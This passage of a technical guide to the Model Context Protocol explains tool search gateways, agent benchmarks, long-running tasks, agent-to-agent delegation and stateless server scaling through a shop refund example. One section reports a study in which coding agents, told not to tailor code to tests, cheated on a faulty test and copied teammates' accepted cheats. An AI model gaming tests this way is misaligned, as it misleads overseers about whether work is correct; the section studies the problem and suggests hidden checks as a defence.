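A gateway could instead add the tools it finds to its own list, so that the model can call them directly. Rhea did this in 2025. Its one permanent tool, `find_tools`, created new tools on the server and sent the client a notice to fetch the list again. The current version of the protocol doesn't allow this, because a list may no longer change as a side effect of another request on the same connection.

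The approach also depended on clients that handle change notices correctly. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, not every client does, but the streaming service Prime Video could load tools gradually because it controls its own clients. If a host inserts new tool definitions near the start of the prompt, it also loses the benefit of prompt caching. The Model Context Protocol's advice for client developers is to add the definitions after the cached part, or to send every call through one fixed tool, as SCOUT does.

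The fixed tool makes supervision harder because every action has the same name. A host that requests approval by tool name receives `execute_tool` whether the agent is looking up an order or refunding one, so it has to check the arguments to tell them apart.

### What search saves, and whether agents do better

Anthropic's first results, in November 2025, suggested that search improved accuracy as well as saving space. In an example with more than 50 tools, search reduced the tokens used before any work began from about 77,000 to 8,700. In internal tests with large sets of tools, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Opus 4.5. Anthropic did not describe the tasks. Opus 4.5 did better with the full list than Opus 4 did with search, so part of the problem was already disappearing as models improved.

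In later tests, OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers connected. Tool search reduced total tokens by 47% and left accuracy the same, VentureBeat reported.

Partee and colleagues used newer models and also measured cost. They ran each of a set of office tasks across Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and similar services twice, once with a fixed list of 100 tools and once with search over the same 100.

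| | Codex with gpt-5.6-luna | Claude Code with Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of runs | 327 | 81 |
| Completed with search | 276 | 74 |
| Completed with the full list | 273 | 76 |
| Change in input tokens | −17.2% | −39.6% |
| Change in total bill | −5.5% | −21.8% |

Search did not measurably change how many tasks the agents completed. The saving on the Codex bill is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 12.0% saving to a 1.3% increase. The bill fell by less than the token count, probably because many of the avoided tokens were cached input, which costs a tenth of the normal price for gpt-5.6-luna.

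The larger saving with Claude Code is hard to attribute to search alone, because in those runs the gateway with search also replaced long tool results with short digests, while the gateway with the full list did not. Tools the agent had found in one session were often still listed in the next, so it seldom had to search.

The number of searches greatly affected input token use. Codex typically used 28% fewer input tokens on tasks where it searched once, but 32% more where it searched three times, because every search adds a step in which the host sends the whole conversation again. On short tasks with catalogues of 8 to 37 tools, search increased input tokens by 22%.

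Partee and colleagues calculate that a fixed list is cheaper below about 25 to 28 tools, based on prices and typical usage. The official advice for client developers is to switch to search when tool definitions reach 1% to 5% of the context window, or 2,000 to 10,000 tokens in a 200,000-token window. The refund application, with perhaps 20 short definitions, can load them all. A company with 300 tools could keep the few that agents use in almost every task loaded and make the rest searchable.

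Poor search can be worse than none. When Laddha and colleagues used BM25 to pick ten candidates out of 2,000 tools, the correct tool was among them only 61% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose correctly in 59% of cases. Its accuracy was 65% when it was given all 2,000 definitions, and 76% with semantic search.

### Tasks that need several tools

Most of these accuracy figures count a search as successful if it finds one suitable tool. The refund case needs several tools, because `refund_card_payment` requires an identifier that only `find_payment` can supply. Such dependencies are common. In the tool sets that Arcade has optimised for agents, 504 of 1,181 tools need an identifier from an earlier call.

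The usual measure can hide this problem. Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models*, tested search by meaning on 121 tools and 140 queries. For 97.1% of the queries, the top three results included at least one relevant tool, but on average they contained only 59.6% of the relevant tools. With ten results, the share rose to 90.6%. The study also reports that search saves 99.6% of tokens whether it returns one definition or ten, which cannot be right if the definitions are a normal length.

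Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, measured how often a search returned every tool a request needed. On a public collection of 7,961 queries, a common method of searching by meaning put the right tool in the top ten for 67% of requests that needed one tool. It found the complete set for 43% of requests that needed two tools, 17% that needed three and 13% that needed four or more.

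Zhang then tested more elaborate methods on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps in which a typical request needs six operations. Even when they returned 16 results, none of the simple methods found all the needed operations for more than 10% of requests. One of the more elaborate methods reached 33% after training on 90 example requests from the same apps. Another, in which a language model browses the catalogue by category, reached 30%, but it took about five minutes and a median of 31 model calls per request. It usually found the operation the user had asked for but missed the ones that supply its inputs.

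The agent nearly always failed when it was missing a tool it needed. Zhang gave it the tools that the trained method found for 60 tasks. It succeeded in all 21 tasks where no needed tool was missing, but in only 2 of the other 39. Those 39 tasks may have been harder, so Zhang repeated them with exactly the right tools, and the agent completed 26. Better search would therefore have prevented most of the failures, but not all.

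An agent can also miss tools because its search request leaves out part of the task. In the Codex runs by Partee and colleagues, the first search returned every necessary tool in 304 of 327 sessions and missed 24 necessary tools in the other 23. Only one of these misses was a ranking error. Ten of the missing tools turned up later, when the agent asked about a part of the task that it had left out of its first search, and no search returned the other 13. The search covered only 100 tools, so ranking errors may be more common in a full catalogue.

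One remedy is to plan before searching. In *Plan or Retrieve First?* (2026), a study from Apple, the model wrote descriptions of the tools a task would probably need, then searched a catalogue of 46,984 operations for real tools that matched. Planning first worked better than searching with the user's request for tasks that needed several tools, but worse for tasks that needed only one. It also roughly doubled the cost, so the study suggests choosing the method for each request.

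A second remedy is to search again as the work goes on, using what the agent has learned so far. *ACE-Router* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to choose the next tool based on the whole conversation. Agents that used it scored 53.4% on a set of realistic MCP tasks, compared with 41.0% for agents that searched by meaning using only the current request. Simply adding the conversation to the search text lowered the score from 41.0% to 35.2% with one embedding model but raised it from 40.7% to 43.6% with another.

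Gateways can also help directly. If the payment server's definitions say which tool supplies `payment_id`, the gateway can return `find_payment` whenever `refund_card_payment` comes up.

### Public registries

Tool search covers only servers that somebody has already connected. To find new ones, developers use public directories. Glama, one of the larger directories, listed more than 8,000 open-source servers in August 2025, according to Pan and colleagues. The MCP project opened a preview of its own registry in September 2025. It stores descriptions of servers and where to get them, and publishers have to prove that they control the GitHub account or web domain in a server's name.

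That check helps a developer tell the payment company's own server from a stranger's copy. It does not show that the code is safe, that anyone maintains it or that the tools work as described. A verified publisher can still write a careless or deliberately misleading definition. Faulty descriptions and missing operations are common in existing servers, and a developer can discover them only by trying the server on real tasks.

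Companies can keep a stricter catalogue for their own agents. At PayPal, an administrator has to approve a server before its tools appear in search results. If the server later fails its health checks, the gateway removes its tools from the index and restores them when the server recovers. Such approval matters more when a host connects to servers on its own. The official advice for client developers describes hosts that keep a list of available servers and connect to one when the model needs it. If that list were a whole public directory, the model would choose which unknown developer's software received the company's data, based on its reading of a description.

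### Signs that discovery is failing

| What the logs show | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to tools that do not exist | The model guessed a name, or the tool has a new one | Return an error that tells the model to search; fetch the list again |
| The agent gives up or finds a workaround, although a suitable tool exists | The search missed the tool, or the agent never searched | Repeat the agent's query by hand and reword the definition |
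| Three or more searches in one task | The definitions are vague, or the agent looks for one step at a time | Let one search cover several steps; keep common tools loaded |
| Rejected inputs on calls that used to work | The index holds an old definition | Compare the index with the server's current list |

SCOUT's definitions include the instruction "Never guess a tool name", but the model may still guess, so the gateway has to reject unknown names. Clients may hide the protocol's own error for an unknown tool from the model, so a gateway with its own `execute_tool` should return an ordinary tool error with advice to search.

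Missed tools are harder to notice because they cause no error. In one day of PayPal's logs, agents searched in 43% of the cases where a client had fetched SCOUT's two tools. Saha and colleagues take this as a sign that models search only when they need to. The logs aren't enough to confirm this, because the other 57% could include conversations where the agent should have searched but didn't. A team can get better evidence by taking a few dozen real requests, listing every tool each one needs, and counting how often the search returns all of them.

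An index also goes out of date when servers change their tools. SCOUT checks for changes every 15 minutes, so an agent can receive an old definition for that long unless somebody forces an update. The software company MuleSoft offers a gateway feature that keeps no copies and queries the live servers at every search. Its results are always current, but each search must wait for the servers to respond. In the refund pipeline, a 15-minute delay would do little harm if the shop had improved the wording of `get_order`. But if the payment company changed an amount field from euros to cents without renaming it, an agent with the old definition could send customers a hundredth of the refund they were owed until the next update.

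## Coordinating many steps, long jobs and other agents

Suppose a fire in a delivery van destroys 20 of the shop's parcels, and a staff member asks the refund application how much the shop owes and to whom. The application has to look up 20 orders and add up the prices. The developers can let the model choose the next call after every result. They can have the model write a short program that makes all the calls and returns only a summary. Or they can write the program themselves and use the model only at set points, a design usually known as a workflow. The `tools/call` messages are the same in all three cases, so the order server does not need to change.

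### Three ways to run a sequence of calls

When the model decides after every result, the host sends it the whole conversation again each time. If the instructions and tool definitions take up P tokens and each call adds r tokens, n calls made one at a time require this many input tokens:

(n + 1) × P + r × n × (n + 1) / 2

Suppose P is 5,000 tokens and r is 500. The model runs 21 times for the 20 lookups, and its input grows from 5,000 to 15,000 tokens. If it writes a script, it runs once to write the script and once to read the output, and the script and output together might add 1,000 tokens. In a workflow, the developers' code finds the orders and adds up the prices, and the model only writes the answer, perhaps from 1,400 tokens of instructions and totals.

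| | Model decides after every result | Model writes a script | Fixed workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model runs | 21 | 2 | 1 |
| Input tokens | 210,000 | 11,000 | 1,400 |
| Waiting for the model, at 2 seconds a run | 42 seconds | 4 seconds | 2 seconds |
| What a supervisor can see | Each call and result in turn, but no full plan beforehand | The script before it runs, and each call if it passes through the host | Steps that developers reviewed before launch, logged in the same form every time |

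The token counts ignore prompt caching and assume one call at a time. The 20 lookups don't depend on one another, so many models can request them all in one output. The model then runs twice and reads 20,000 tokens, so most of the saving doesn't require a script. Scripts have a clearer advantage when results are long or when each call needs the result of the one before. For example, `refund_card_payment` needs an identifier from `find_payment`.

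Anthropic calls the script method programmatic tool calling. In its tests on complex research tasks, average token use fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose slightly on two sets of questions, from 25.6% to 28.5% and from 46.5% to 51.2%. The saving is much smaller than in the van example, probably because research often requires the model to read the results themselves, not just their sum. Anthropic advises against the method for single calls, quick lookups and tasks where the model should reason about every intermediate result.

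A supervisor can still see the calls a script makes. On Anthropic's platform, the script runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and pauses whenever it needs a tool. The host receives a tool request with a `caller` field showing that it came from code, runs the tool and returns the result to the script. The host can log each call or hold it for approval. Developers have to enable each tool for use in scripts, so the shop could enable `get_order` and leave out `refund_card_payment`. If a script contacted the servers directly, the shop would need a gateway to get the same record.

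But when a script processes the results, the model sees less of them. Suppose one of the 20 orders carries the note "replacement sent on Monday". A model reading the results might leave that customer out because of the note. A script that reads only the price and the delivery status will add the order to the total, and the summary will not show the error.

Scripts also need results in a predictable format. The order server's sentence "A-1042: one lamp, 84.00 EUR" is easy for a model to read, but a script that picks the price out of it may break when the wording changes. Servers that agents will call from scripts should return `structuredContent` and declare an output schema.

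A fixed workflow suits the ordinary refund. The model reads the customer's letter and outputs an order number and the type of complaint. Code then checks that the order belongs to this customer, looks up the parcel's status with the carrier, checks for an earlier refund and makes the payment. The model then drafts the reply. The model can still misread the letter, but it cannot skip a check. But a request for half the money back and a new lampshade fits none of the branches, so the workflow has to pass the case to a person or an agent.

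The shop can combine the methods by putting the payment steps behind one tool, `refund_lost_order`, which an agent can call after investigating an unusual case.

### How errors add up over many steps

Long sequences fail more often than their individual steps. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole sequence succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 20-step sequence therefore succeeds 82% of the time if each step has a 99% chance of success, and 36% of the time if each has a 95% chance. To complete all 20 steps nine times out of ten, an agent would need a success rate of about 99.5% per step.

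Real steps are seldom independent. Suppose each of 20 steps fails in 5% of runs, but only when the payment company's service is down for the whole run. The failures then all fall in the same runs, so 95% of runs succeed, compared with 36% if the steps failed independently. In general, a run's chance of success is the product of each step's chance of succeeding given that all earlier steps did. These chances are often higher than the steps' overall success rates, because a run that has gone well so far is often an easy one.

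Dependence between steps can also make things worse. If the agent misreads the order number as A-1024, and that order exists, every later call can succeed even though the money goes to the wrong customer. A dashboard that counts failed calls will not show this error.

The simple formula also leaves out recovery. If an agent notices and repairs a share c of its failed steps, the success rate per step rises from p to p + (1 − p) × c. If p is 95% and c is 80%, the rate per step rises to 99%, and the chance of completing all 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Better recovery can therefore raise the completion rate as much as a much more reliable model would.

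An agent can recover from a failed step only if it learns of the failure and can safely repeat the step. A server helps by returning `isError` with a clear explanation, but nothing alerts the agent to a refund of 84 cents instead of 84 euros. An ordinary refund is also unsafe to repeat. Developers can add checks where unnoticed mistakes would be expensive, such as code that compares the refund with the order price before the payment goes out.

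### Benchmarks with real MCP servers

*MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on long tasks that change data. Its 127 tasks use five servers, which connect to the note-taking service Notion, the code-hosting site GitHub, a file system, a PostgreSQL database and a web browser. Each task starts from a prepared state, such as a project with a realistic history, and a script then checks whether the final state meets the task's requirements. Models took an average of 16.2 turns and 17.4 tool calls per task.

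GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort, the best model at the time, completed 52.6% of the tasks on an average run. Newer models have since overtaken it. Wu and colleagues ran each task four times, and GPT-5 solved 33.9% of the tasks in all four runs and 68.5% in at least one. It therefore solved roughly a third of the tasks reliably, a third sometimes and the rest never. If it had had an independent 52.6% chance of solving each task on each run, it would have solved about 8% in all four runs and 95% in at least one.

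Retrying a failed task can help only if the model sometimes solves it, and something still has to identify the successful run. MCPMark checks each run with a script and resets the data between runs, but the shop has no script to check whether every complaint was resolved correctly, and it can't reset a customer's bank account.

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of shorter tasks with more recent scores. Its 1,000 tasks cover 36 servers and 220 tools. Each task typically takes three to six calls, usually on more than one server, and in about a third of the tasks the next call depends on an earlier result. The agent sees 10 to 25 tools, including 5 to 10 plausible ones that it doesn't need, and the request doesn't name any tools or servers.

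In one task, the model must find the abstract of a paper on advertising and the date and location of the user's most successful campaign in a given period. The correct answer consists of five claims, including that three campaigns tied for first place. A second model scores each claim 1, 0.5 or 0, and an answer passes if the average is at least 0.75. GLM 4.5 found the paper but searched for the campaigns in the wrong place and stopped looking, so it scored 0.4. GPT-5 found the data in Notion, reported the tie and scored 1.

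In October 2026, Muse Spark 1.1 led the leaderboard of Scale AI, the company that runs the benchmark, with 88.1%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 with 85.8%. The margins of error are about two points either way, so the order of the top models is uncertain. The highest score in the original paper was 62.3%, for Claude Opus 4.5, but it is not directly comparable with the October scores. In April 2026, Scale AI upgraded the judge, added retries for temporary tool errors and replaced a limit of 20 turns with one of 100 tool calls. Opus 4.5 now scores 69.8%, so part of the apparent progress comes from these changes.

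The judge is another source of uncertainty. In a check of 100 tasks before the upgrade, its verdicts matched the majority of three human raters 78% of the time. The judge is also given only the final answer, so an agent could pass after changing something it should have left alone. An answer can also pass with one claim in five missing, which is tolerable in a research summary but not in a refund if the missing claim is the amount. A team choosing a model for the refund application would learn more by running a few dozen of its own past cases several times each in a test copy of its systems and checking the final balances with a script.

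### Long jobs with the Tasks extension

The carrier's claims agent may take days to investigate a lost parcel. An ordinary tool call would have to stay open that long, and a broken connection would lose the answer. The protocol's optional Tasks extension lets a server return a receipt at once and deliver the result later. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* currently allows this only for tool calls.

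Suppose that the carrier offers a tool called `file_claim`. The shop's client includes `io.modelcontextprotocol/tasks` among its capabilities when it calls the tool. This means only that the client can handle a task, and the server decides whether to create one. The carrier's server responds:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 31,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "task",
    "taskId": "c7b1f0e2-5d0a-4c1e-9a57-2f6f0b8d1e44",
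    "status": "working",
    "statusMessage": "Searching the depot.",
    "createdAt": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
    "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
    "ttlMs": 1209600000,
    "pollIntervalMs": 3600000
  }
}
```

The server must have stored the task before it sends this response, so that the client can ask about it immediately. `pollIntervalMs` suggests checking once an hour. `ttlMs` gives the task a lifetime of 14 days from its creation, after which the server may delete it. The exchange then continues as follows:

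1. The client saves the `taskId` in permanent storage, so that it can carry on after a crash.
2. It sends `tasks/get` with this identifier about once an hour. While the investigation continues, the status remains `working`.
3. If the carrier needs information, the status changes to `input_required`, and the response lists the questions under `inputRequests`.
4. The client collects the answers and sends them with `tasks/update`. The server acknowledges them, and the client goes back to polling.
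5. The final `tasks/get` response contains the status `completed` and the result that the tool call would normally have returned.

On the third day, for example, the carrier might want to know whether the neighbours have the parcel:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 80,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "taskId": "c7b1f0e2-5d0a-4c1e-9a57-2f6f0b8d1e44",
    "status": "input_required",
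    "createdAt": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
    "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-12-03T14:20:00Z",
    "ttlMs": 1209600000,
    "pollIntervalMs": 3600000,
    "inputRequests": {
      "neighbours": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Has the customer asked the neighbours?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "asked": { "type": "boolean" } },
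            "required": ["asked"]
          }
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

`resultType` is `complete` although the claim is still open, because it describes the poll response, not the claim. The host has to read `status` for the claim's progress. The server repeats an unanswered question at every poll, so the client should recognise the key `neighbours` and not ask the staff again each hour.

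The status `completed` also covers unsuccessful jobs, including those that end in a tool error marked with `isError` and claims that the carrier investigated and turned down. The extension reserves `failed` for protocol errors. A host that refunds customers whenever a claim is `completed` would lose money by refunding rejected claims.

Suppose the parcel turns up and the shop sends `tasks/cancel`. The server must acknowledge the request but doesn't have to stop the work, which may finish before the cancellation takes effect. The specification lets a client stop tracking the task as soon as it has sent the cancellation, but if the task can move money, the client should keep polling until the server reports how the task ended.

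Ordinary code can do all the polling without calling a model, including the roughly 120 hourly checks for a five-day investigation. The client can also subscribe to status changes, but a server does not have to send them. The host still has to save the agent's conversation and resume it when the result arrives, because the extension keeps only the server's side of the job.

The current design replaces an experimental version from November 2025, in which clients had to hold a connection open to retrieve a result. The Model Context Protocol proposal for the redesign explains that the earlier method for listing tasks was removed because, without sessions, many servers can't tell which tasks belong to which caller, so a list could reveal other people's tasks. On those servers, the task's identifier is the only protection, and the shop should treat it like a password. If the shop loses the identifier,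 the protocol offers no other way to find the claim.

Not every host supports the Tasks extension, so developers should check theirs before relying on a tool that requires it. If the carrier's server can handle a claim only as a task, it must reject calls from clients without the extension with error `-32021`.

### Sampling, and why new servers should avoid it

Some servers need a language model for part of their work. The carrier's server, for example, might need to reduce a long depot report to two sentences. It could use the host's model through sampling, an older feature of MCP. In the current version, the server answers the tool call with `input_required` and a `sampling/createMessage` request that contains the text and the instructions. The client runs its model and sends the original call again with the model's output attached.

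With sampling, the server's developers did not need an account with a model provider. The host could inspect the instructions, show them to the user or refuse to run them. But the host paid for the tokens, and the developers could not test their instructions properly because they could not know which model would run them.

The 2026-07-28 version deprecates sampling, so it still works but new software should not adopt it. The Model Context Protocol changelog recommends calling a model provider's API directly but does not give reasons. Patchy support among hosts probably contributed, since a server that depended on sampling was useless in many of them. Sampling also fits badly with a protocol without sessions, because a server that needs ten model responses in sequence has to interrupt the call ten times. The release-candidate announcement promises at least twelve months between deprecation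 and removal, so sampling should work until at least late July 2027.

The replacement is simpler to build but harder to supervise. If the carrier's server uses its own model, the shop no longer sees the model's instructions, and the customer's details may go to a model provider the shop did not choose. If that model also picks tools, the server is itself an agent, even though the shop's client receives only a tool name and a result.

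### Another agent as a tool, or as a partner

The shop can also divide the work among its own agents. One agent could read customers' letters and pass only the order number and type of complaint to the agent with access to payments. This keeps the second agent's context short and reduces its exposure to text from strangers. But the summary may omit that the customer would prefer a new lamp to a refund, and the payment agent cannot detect the omission.

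A separate standard, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), covers communication with agents that belong to other companies. Google introduced it in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. An A2A agent publishes an "agent card", a document that lists its skills, address and login method. When another agent sends it a message, it either replies directly or opens a task, during which the two can exchange further messages. The receiving agent doesn't have to reveal its instructions, tools or reasoning.

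| | Claims agent offered as an MCP tool | Claims agent reached through A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The shop's agent keeps the goal and requests one defined operation, with inputs that fit a schema | The shop's agent hands over part of the goal in a message, and the claims agent works out the steps |
| State | The carrier's server stores the job; the host keeps the conversation and the task identifier | The claims agent also keeps the history of its exchange with the shop's agent |
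| Questions during the work | Usually go to a person, through elicitation | Go to the shop's agent, which can answer or ask a person |
| Responsibility for the work | The shop for choosing the operation and its inputs, the carrier for carrying it out | The carrier also for choosing the steps |

The table describes the usual division of work. Neither protocol determines who pays for a mistake. The shop still owes its customer a correct refund, and whether it can recover the money from the carrier depends on their contract. With either protocol, the shop should check important answers against its own records.

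The shop also has to keep track of the whole case. If it refunds the customer on the first day and the carrier compensates them on the fifth, both agents have done their jobs, but the customer has received 168 euros for an 84-euro lamp. Only a record that covers both payments can prevent this, and the shop is the obvious party to keep it.

Since the Tasks extension lets a tool run for days and request input, long jobs alone are no longer a good reason to use A2A. A standard claim to a carrier needs a tracking number and a value, so an MCP tool is enough. A2A makes more sense when the request will change as the two agents discuss it, as in a dispute over a pallet of partly damaged goods. The carrier may also support only one of the protocols, which would settle the choice. An agent that receives its assignment through A2A can still use MCP for its own tools.

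### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share records can learn to cheat from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that correct code would fail it. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

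Rejecting cheats only partly stopped later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Starting fresh also seemed to reduce cheating. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

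The experiments did not test MCP. The agents had five simple tools for handling files, running tests and submitting work, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. But the shop's agents could also learn to cheat from each other if they share case notes. If one agent gets a refund through by recording a late parcel as lost, and the notes show the case as approved, other agents might do the same. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it has passed tests that the agents cannot see. The shop could do this by checking each refund against the carrier's own records before the case enters the shared notes.

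## Running servers for large numbers of agents

The payment company in the refund pipeline serves thousands of shops, so it runs copies of its MCP server on several machines behind a load balancer, a program that spreads incoming requests over the machines. The simplest kind uses round robin, giving each machine a request in turn. Until July 2026, MCP's sessions often made round robin impossible.

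### Why sessions were hard to scale

Under the 2025-11-25 version of the protocol, a client had to send an `initialize` request with its protocol version and capabilities before it could call a tool, and the server replied with its own. The server could then assign a session identifier, which Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025) required the client to include in a header of every later request.

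If the machine that answered `initialize` kept the session in its memory, the other machines could not handle the client's next request. Operators could solve this with sticky routing or a shared session store. With sticky routing, the load balancer sends each client back to the same machine, but some machines then get more work than others, and a machine's sessions are lost if it fails. A shared store lets every machine look up any session, but it is another system to run, and lookups take time.

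Sessions were also an unreliable place to keep data because the protocol never defined how long one should last. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one session until the user closed the program. A shopping basket stored in the session would vanish between calls from ChatGPT, and in a desktop application unrelated conversations would share it.

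### The same call in both versions

Suppose that the refund application wants the payment for order A-1042. In the 2025-11-25 version, it has to open a session first:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "initialize",
 "params": {"protocolVersion": "2025-11-25",
            "capabilities": {"elicitation": {}},
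            "clientInfo": {"name": "refund-desk", "version": "3.1"}}}
```

The server's reply includes a session identifier. The client confirms that it is ready with a short `notifications/initialized` message, and only then calls the tool:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2025-11-25
MCP-Session-Id: 1868a90c-3a3f-4f5b

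{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "find_payment",
            "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1042"}}}
```

In the 2026-07-28 version, one request is enough:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: find_payment

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
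 "params": {"name": "find_payment",
            "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1042"},
            "_meta": {
              "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
              "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {"elicitation": {}},
              "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {"name": "refund-desk", "version": "3.1"}}}}
```

The `_meta` block adds about 200 characters to every request but no tokens to the model's input.

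Suppose the payment company has three machines, A, B and C, and B fails. The middle column covers the case where each machine keeps its sessions in memory.

| Event | 2025-11-25 | 2026-07-28 |
|---|---|---|
| The client makes contact | B answers `initialize` and creates the session | The client needs no opening exchange |
| The client calls `find_payment` | The load balancer has to choose B | The load balancer can choose any machine and happens to choose B |
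| B fails, and the client makes its next call | A receives the call, does not recognise the session and rejects it; the client opens a new session and calls again | A receives the call and answers it |
| B fails while working on a call | The client can reconnect and collect the reply only if B had saved its messages where A or C can read them | The client gets no reply and has to send a new request |

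With a shared session store, A could have continued B's session. But according to Alexander, the official TypeScript kit had no public way to rebuild a session on another machine, so developers using it could not easily set this up.

A client can call `server/discover` to get a server's protocol versions and capabilities in advance. Every server must support this method, but clients don't have to use it. If a client sends a request in a version that the server doesn't support, the server returns an error listing the versions it does support, and the client tries again with one of those.

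### Routing by header

Using the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers, the payment company's gateway could allow `find_payment` calls without a limit, restrict each shop to ten `refund_card_payment` calls a minute, and send the refund calls to a separate group of machines.

A gateway can safely apply rules based on a request's headers only if the headers match the body. Otherwise a client could write `find_payment` in the header and `refund_card_payment` in the body, and avoid the limit on refunds. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare the two and reject a mismatch with error `-32020`. Servers on older versions of the protocol don't make this comparison, so the gateway should also check the version header and reject requests that give an older version or none.

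Tool developers can also have clients copy individual arguments into headers. If the definition of a database tool marks its `region` argument with `x-mcp-header`, the client must send a header such as `Mcp-Param-Region: us-west1`, and a gateway can pass the query to the right data centre. This could also help with search systems such as PayPal's SCOUT, where every call has the name `execute_tool`. If the definition of `execute_tool` marks the argument that contains the real tool's name, the load balancer can distinguish a lookup from a refund. Developers should not mark arguments that contain personal data, because many systems write headers to their logs.

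### State handles

A stateless protocol can still serve an application that has to remember something. The server stores the data and returns a state handle, an identifier that later calls include as an ordinary argument. Alexander's example is a shopping basket. The agent makes three calls, shown here without the surrounding message:

```json
{ "name": "create_basket", "arguments": {} }

{ "name": "add_item",
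  "arguments": { "basket_id": "bsk_a1b2c3", "sku": "shoes" } }

{ "name": "checkout",
  "arguments": { "basket_id": "bsk_a1b2c3" } }
```

The first call returns `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model copies it into the other two calls. If the server keeps its baskets in a database that all three machines can read, each call can go to a different machine. The company no longer needs a session store, but it still needs this database.

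Handles also let agents share some data and keep other data separate. Suppose three agents look for products on different websites and need to put them in one basket. If they shared a session, they would also share a browser and interfere with one another's browsing, but if they used separate sessions, each would have its own basket. With handles, the orchestrating agent creates one basket and gives its identifier to all three agents, and each agent opens its own browser.

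The protocol has no special type for handles, so their quality depends on the server's developers. Alexander recommends that they:

- use identifiers that a model cannot guess or take apart, such as `bsk_a1b2c3`;
- say in the tool's description how long the data will last, for example "baskets expire after 24 hours without use";
- return an error such as "basket bsk_a1b2c3 has expired", so that the model knows to create a new one;
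- offer a tool that deletes the data and, if possible, one that lists what the caller has created.

The server must also check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle. Kearns (2026), in *MCP in production*, adds that clean-up is now entirely the server's job, since there is no session that ends when a client disconnects. Some frameworks do part of this work. FastMCP, for example, offers a form of session state built on handles.

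The main new risk is that the model loses or miscopies the handle. Alexander says current models reliably carry file paths, commit identifiers and similar strings through long conversations, but gives no error rates. The model is more likely to lose the handle when a host summarises a long conversation to save space, because the summary may omit it. As Alexander points out, the agent would then have forgotten the basket's contents under the old design too, but with a working session it could still have asked for the basket or checked out. With handles, it needs a tool that lists its baskets, or a host that saves handles outside the conversation.

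### When the reply gets lost

In older versions, servers were not supposed to treat a broken connection as a cancellation, and a client could reconnect and collect missed messages if the server had saved them. In the current version, if the stream carrying a reply breaks, the server must treat the request as cancelled and should stop work as soon as practical. The client can no longer resume the stream and has to send a new request with a new `id`. Hefner and Roth (2025) explain in *Make MCP Stateless* that resuming a stream would force the server to keep data about each request after the connection failed. They direct developers to tasks for work that has to survive a disconnection.

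For a lookup, the loss costs only time. A refund is more serious:

1. The host sends `refund_card_payment` for payment `pay_7731` and 8,400 cents.
2. Machine B returns 84 euros to the customer's card.
3. The connection breaks before B's reply reaches the host.
4. The host sends the call again with a new `id`, and the load balancer gives it to machine C.
5. C has no sign that this is a repeat, and returns another 84 euros.

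The cancellation rule doesn't help, because B can't stop a payment it has already made. Some payment systems don't allow refunds that total more than the customer paid, which would block this second refund, but a repeated partial refund of 30 euros would usually go through.

Several parts of an agent system may independently retry a failed tool call. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) lists four: the HTTP client, the agent framework, the orchestration layer and the model, which may call the tool again after reading an error. If each makes up to three attempts, one failing call can become 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 calls.

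### Preventing a second payment

The payment company can make the refund idempotent, which means that repeating the call has the same effect as making it once. A common way is to give each intended refund a unique key. The payment company adds a required argument to its tool, here called `request_key`:

```json
{
  "payment_id": "pay_7731",
  "amount_cents": 8400,
  "request_key": "refund-A-1042-lost-parcel"
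}
```

The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The host's code creates the key and saves it with the customer's case before it sends anything.
2. Machine B looks for the key in a database that all three machines share. It finds nothing, so it records the key, the payment and the amount, and marks the refund as started.
3. B returns the 84 euros and saves the result next to the key.
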